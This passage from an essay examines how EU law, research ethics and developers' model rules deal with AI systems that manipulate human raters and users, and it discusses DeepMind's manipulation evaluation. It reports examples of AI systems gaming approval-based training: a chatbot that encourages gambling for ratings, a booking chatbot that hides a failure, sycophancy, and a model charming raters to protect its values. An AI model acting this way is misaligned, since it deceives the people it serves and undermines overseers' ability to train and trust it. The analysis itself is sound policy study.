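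The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a system on the market or into service. According to the Commission, developers at this stage may experiment with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product. Much paid rating happens at this stage, so the ban does not protect contractors misled by an unreleased model.

The exemption does not cover a released product or testing in real-world conditions. A company that tests a new version on some of its customers, as OpenAI did before the April 2025 update, probably can't rely on the exemption. The ban therefore protects users who click a thumbs-up button better than it protects contractors.

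The Commission interprets "subliminal" broadly. Its examples include images that flash by too quickly to notice and misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. An AI assistant that highlighted spelling mistakes so that raters overlooked an invented statistic might qualify. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's circumstances, and they can count even if the person is aware of them but cannot resist. The therapy chatbot's encouragement plausibly exploits a weakness. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, and telling a traveller that a failed booking succeeded is one example.

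### Whether anyone has to intend it

The Commission applies the ban even to systems that manipulate without any human intending them to. It reads "purposefully" as covering techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice. One of its examples is a system that learns to "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback through manipulation. It also notes that a system may learn to deceive simply because deception improves its performance.

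The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation can also apply when nobody intended to distort behaviour. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, whereas the final law covers techniques with that objective or that effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reaches the same conclusion about intent.

The Commission judges a company largely by what it could have foreseen and prevented, rather than by what it intended. The ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the company took appropriate precautions against likely serious harm. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts may also fall outside it if the company has told users about the chatbot's limits, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health.

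The exception for incidental behaviour is hard to apply to trained systems. Nobody planned for the therapy chatbot to encourage gambling, but it kept doing so because this raised its ratings. That behaviour is not incidental on Klenk's account, which is based on function instead of intention. A developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings today would also struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable, since researchers have published experiments showing it.

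The Court could still disagree with the Commission. In its guidelines, the Commission says the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high, and applying "purposefully" to something nobody planned is not clearly a narrow interpretation.

### How much a decision has to change

The third condition is that the system must substantially reduce someone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission takes an informed decision to require knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. It contrasts reducing this ability with lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and helps people evaluate it for themselves.

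Even if an AI system had written the reworded question, the effect would probably be too small. The rewording changed the answers of about 7 raters in 100, all of whom could read both outputs. Wen's experiment is a stronger example because, after the model's training, evaluators approved most of its wrong answers to reading questions.

Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group, a standard they take from consumer law. An average user of the therapy chatbot gets sound advice, so this standard could miss the 2% who do not. The Commission partly addresses this problem by allowing authorities to examine the effect on particular people when a system tailors its influence to them.

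Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness does not count as such a situation, though a company that exploits it may still break Article 5(1)(a).

### Whether a mistaken rating can do significant harm

The Act does not define significant harm. The Commission includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. To judge whether harm is significant, it considers how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small effects can also add up to significant harm.

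A mistaken rating rarely harms the rater this much. Wen's evaluators lost $1.50 for each wrong judgment. But the Act also covers harm to other people, and a mistaken rating can help train a system that millions use. Suppose a model persuades raters that dangerous medical advice is sound. The developer trains on their approval, the finished model repeats the advice, and a patient who follows it ends up in hospital.

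A lawyer could argue that the model's influence on the raters was reasonably likely to harm the patient. The developer controls training, so it could not easily dismiss training as an outside cause. But any one rating has almost no effect on the finished model, so the argument works better for a pattern of mistakes across many raters. Even then, if those raters worked before the product's release, the research exemption probably still applies.

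Applying the ban to the finished model's influence on the patient would be simpler. The Commission gives a similar example of a well-being chatbot that leads some users to exercise excessively without resting or drinking water, putting them at risk of a heart attack. If the provider has not taken appropriate precautions, the ban applies even though the provider never intended the harm. A therapy chatbot that encourages a gambling addict could break the ban for the same reason. The case of the booking chatbot is less clear, since missing a dinner reservation is not significant harm but missing a flight to an operation might be.

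Because of the harm condition, the law can treat Bob's and Diana's cases differently, even though their ratings alone would not show the difference. The Commission does not expect significant harm from a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, so the ban would not apply. Diana's personal trainer would probably be allowed too, but a system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist might break the ban if his new beliefs led to serious harm. The law therefore allows some hidden influence when its results are good, which a strict transparency test would not.

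### Rules without a high harm threshold

Other European rules apply to less serious cases. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Designers call these practices dark patterns. Examples include giving one choice more prominence, repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice, and making a service harder to leave than to join. The Commission also treats dark patterns as manipulative or deceptive techniques under the AI Act, but only when they are likely to cause significant harm.

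Article 25 fits rating screens quite well. A large, colourful thumbs-up beside a small grey thumbs-down makes one answer more prominent, and an app that keeps asking for a rating until it gets a good one pesters people in much the way the article describes. It would not matter whether an AI system or a person designed the screen.

But the article covers only online platforms, which store information for users and spread it to the public. These include social networks, but generally not private conversations with a chatbot or a contractor's rating screen. The article also excludes practices that the EU's main consumer and data protection laws already cover.

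The consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, does not require significant harm either. It prohibits misleading practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision about a transaction, and even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it badly. This law would be a more natural way to challenge the booking chatbot than the AI Act. It would be less useful against a leading rating question, because contractors are not acting as consumers and clicking a thumbs-up is not a purchase.

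### Measuring manipulation without causing harm

Researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm to find out whether a system would do so, so Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (March 2026) measured smaller effects. It defines manipulation by its method, as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens someone's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Manipulation in this sense always causes "process harm", even if it fails. It causes "outcome harm" only if the person changes their beliefs or behaviour and the change is bad for them.

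The study tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health. About a third read information cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with the model for at least five turns while it pursued a hidden goal, such as turning them against a policy or towards a riskier investment. The model was instructed to use particular manipulative tactics in one version, and in the other was given the goal but told not to deceive people or invent information.

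Participants rated their views on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after their conversations with the model. They could then act on those views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The researchers had another AI model check the first model's replies in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for such tactics and in 8.8% when they did not.

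More manipulation did not reliably change more minds. The table compares how the two versions of the model affected people's beliefs.

| Topic | Compared with the information cards | Effect of telling the model to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed beliefs more often | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed beliefs more often | Strengthened existing views more often, but did not reverse views significantly more often |
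| Health | Mixed: without these instructions, the model strengthened existing views less often than the cards did | Reversed views more often |

Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when somebody was already resisting.

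The researchers call this measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts people who changed their investment after learning how the funds worked in the same way as people whom the model frightened into it. It therefore does not measure how many people the model manipulated. The 8.8% also does not measure how often the model manipulates people in ordinary use, because the researchers had given it a hidden goal. The eight tactics leave out flattery and unjustified confidence, two of the main things that training on approval can reward, so a very sycophantic model could get an excellent score.

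### Deceiving people in research

The DeepMind researchers deceived their participants too. They invented the charities participants thought they were donating to and the investments they thought they were risking a bonus on. An internal ethics committee, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. Afterwards, participants watched a video and read an explanation, then took a compulsory quiz to check their understanding.

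Research ethics allows deception of this kind under certain conditions. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles for American research, lets researchers withhold information only if the study requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for telling participants afterwards where appropriate. The American Psychological Association's ethics code prohibits deceiving participants about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. It requires researchers to explain any deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data.

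These rules would suit many experiments on raters. A developer could test two wordings without telling raters how they differ, then explain the difference and remove the answers of anyone who objected. The deadline would be useful because data collection normally ends before training begins, so raters could withdraw their answers before a model is trained on them.

But telling people afterwards doesn't necessarily undo the influence, as the study of care directives found. A right to withdraw also does little to protect raters who don't realise that the wording of a question swayed them.

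It is unclear how far research ethics rules apply to commercial rating. American federal rules protect people about whom a researcher collects information, and a company could argue that its raters provide information about chatbots, not about themselves. That argument is plausible for routine rating, but much less so when the company compares wordings to see which one changes raters' answers, because it is then studying the raters. The psychologists' code binds members of their association but not AI companies.

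### What developers tell their models

Developers have also written rules for the models themselves. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants its models to have. Anthropic uses the document in training and gives it final authority over its other guidance. The company admits that Claude may not always behave as the document describes, and the document does not fully fit some of the company's specialised models.

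The January 2026 text tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should not flatter people or try to make them use it more for the sake of engagement. As a check, the constitution says that if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

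This check resembles Rawls's publicity principle and has the same weakness, since it requires only a willingness to disclose. It would catch the booking chatbot, which could hardly tell the user that it was hiding a failed booking to get a better rating. But the therapy chatbot usually justified encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user, and a model that reasoned this way might be willing to disclose what it was doing. A model also can't disclose an influence it hasn't detected, such as a confident tone that training has gradually reinforced.

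OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The December 2025 version forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda by manipulating them psychologically, concealing relevant facts or emphasising facts selectively. It also tells the model not to be sycophantic or to let the phrasing of a question change the facts in its answer. That last requirement is easy to test by asking the same question in several ways, which makes it more practical than asking whether a model would be comfortable with disclosure.

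A written rule does little if training rewards the behavior it forbids. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy in February 2025, but the company had no release test for it when an update two months later made ChatGPT flatter its users.

Both documents mainly govern how a model treats the people it talks to. Anthropic also tells Claude not to influence its own training in ways that the people responsible for it have prohibited or would prohibit. This rule comes closer to the problem of manipulating raters, and would cover a model that deliberately charmed them to protect its current values. It applies less clearly to a model that has no such plan but whose charming answers earn higher scores.

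The table compares the rules, and DeepMind's definition of manipulation, with the three tests.

| Rule or definition | Transparency | Reversibility | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Partly: it targets hidden influence, but only if significant harm is likely | Partly: it covers influence people cannot resist, but gives no right to change an answer | Partly: it covers misleading information and impaired decisions, again only with significant harm |
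| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Partly: it bans deceptive design | Partly: it can cover pestering and obstacles to leaving | Partly: it protects informed decisions |
| Research ethics | Yes, though the explanation may come afterwards | Yes, through the right to withdraw data | No |
| Anthropic's constitution | Partly: Claude should be willing to disclose its influence | Partly: it bars exploiting weaknesses, but gives no right to change an answer | Yes |
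| OpenAI's Model Spec | Partly: it bans concealing relevant facts | No | Yes |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | Yes, as part of its definition | No | Yes |

Only research ethics gives people a way to withdraw their answers. None of these rules clearly applies to a company employee who rewrites a rating question to get the answer the company wants. The AI Act and the developers' documents cover what AI systems do, and Article 25 covers online platforms. To close this gap, a company could extend its own rules to the staff who write its rating tasks, and publish the wordings they use.
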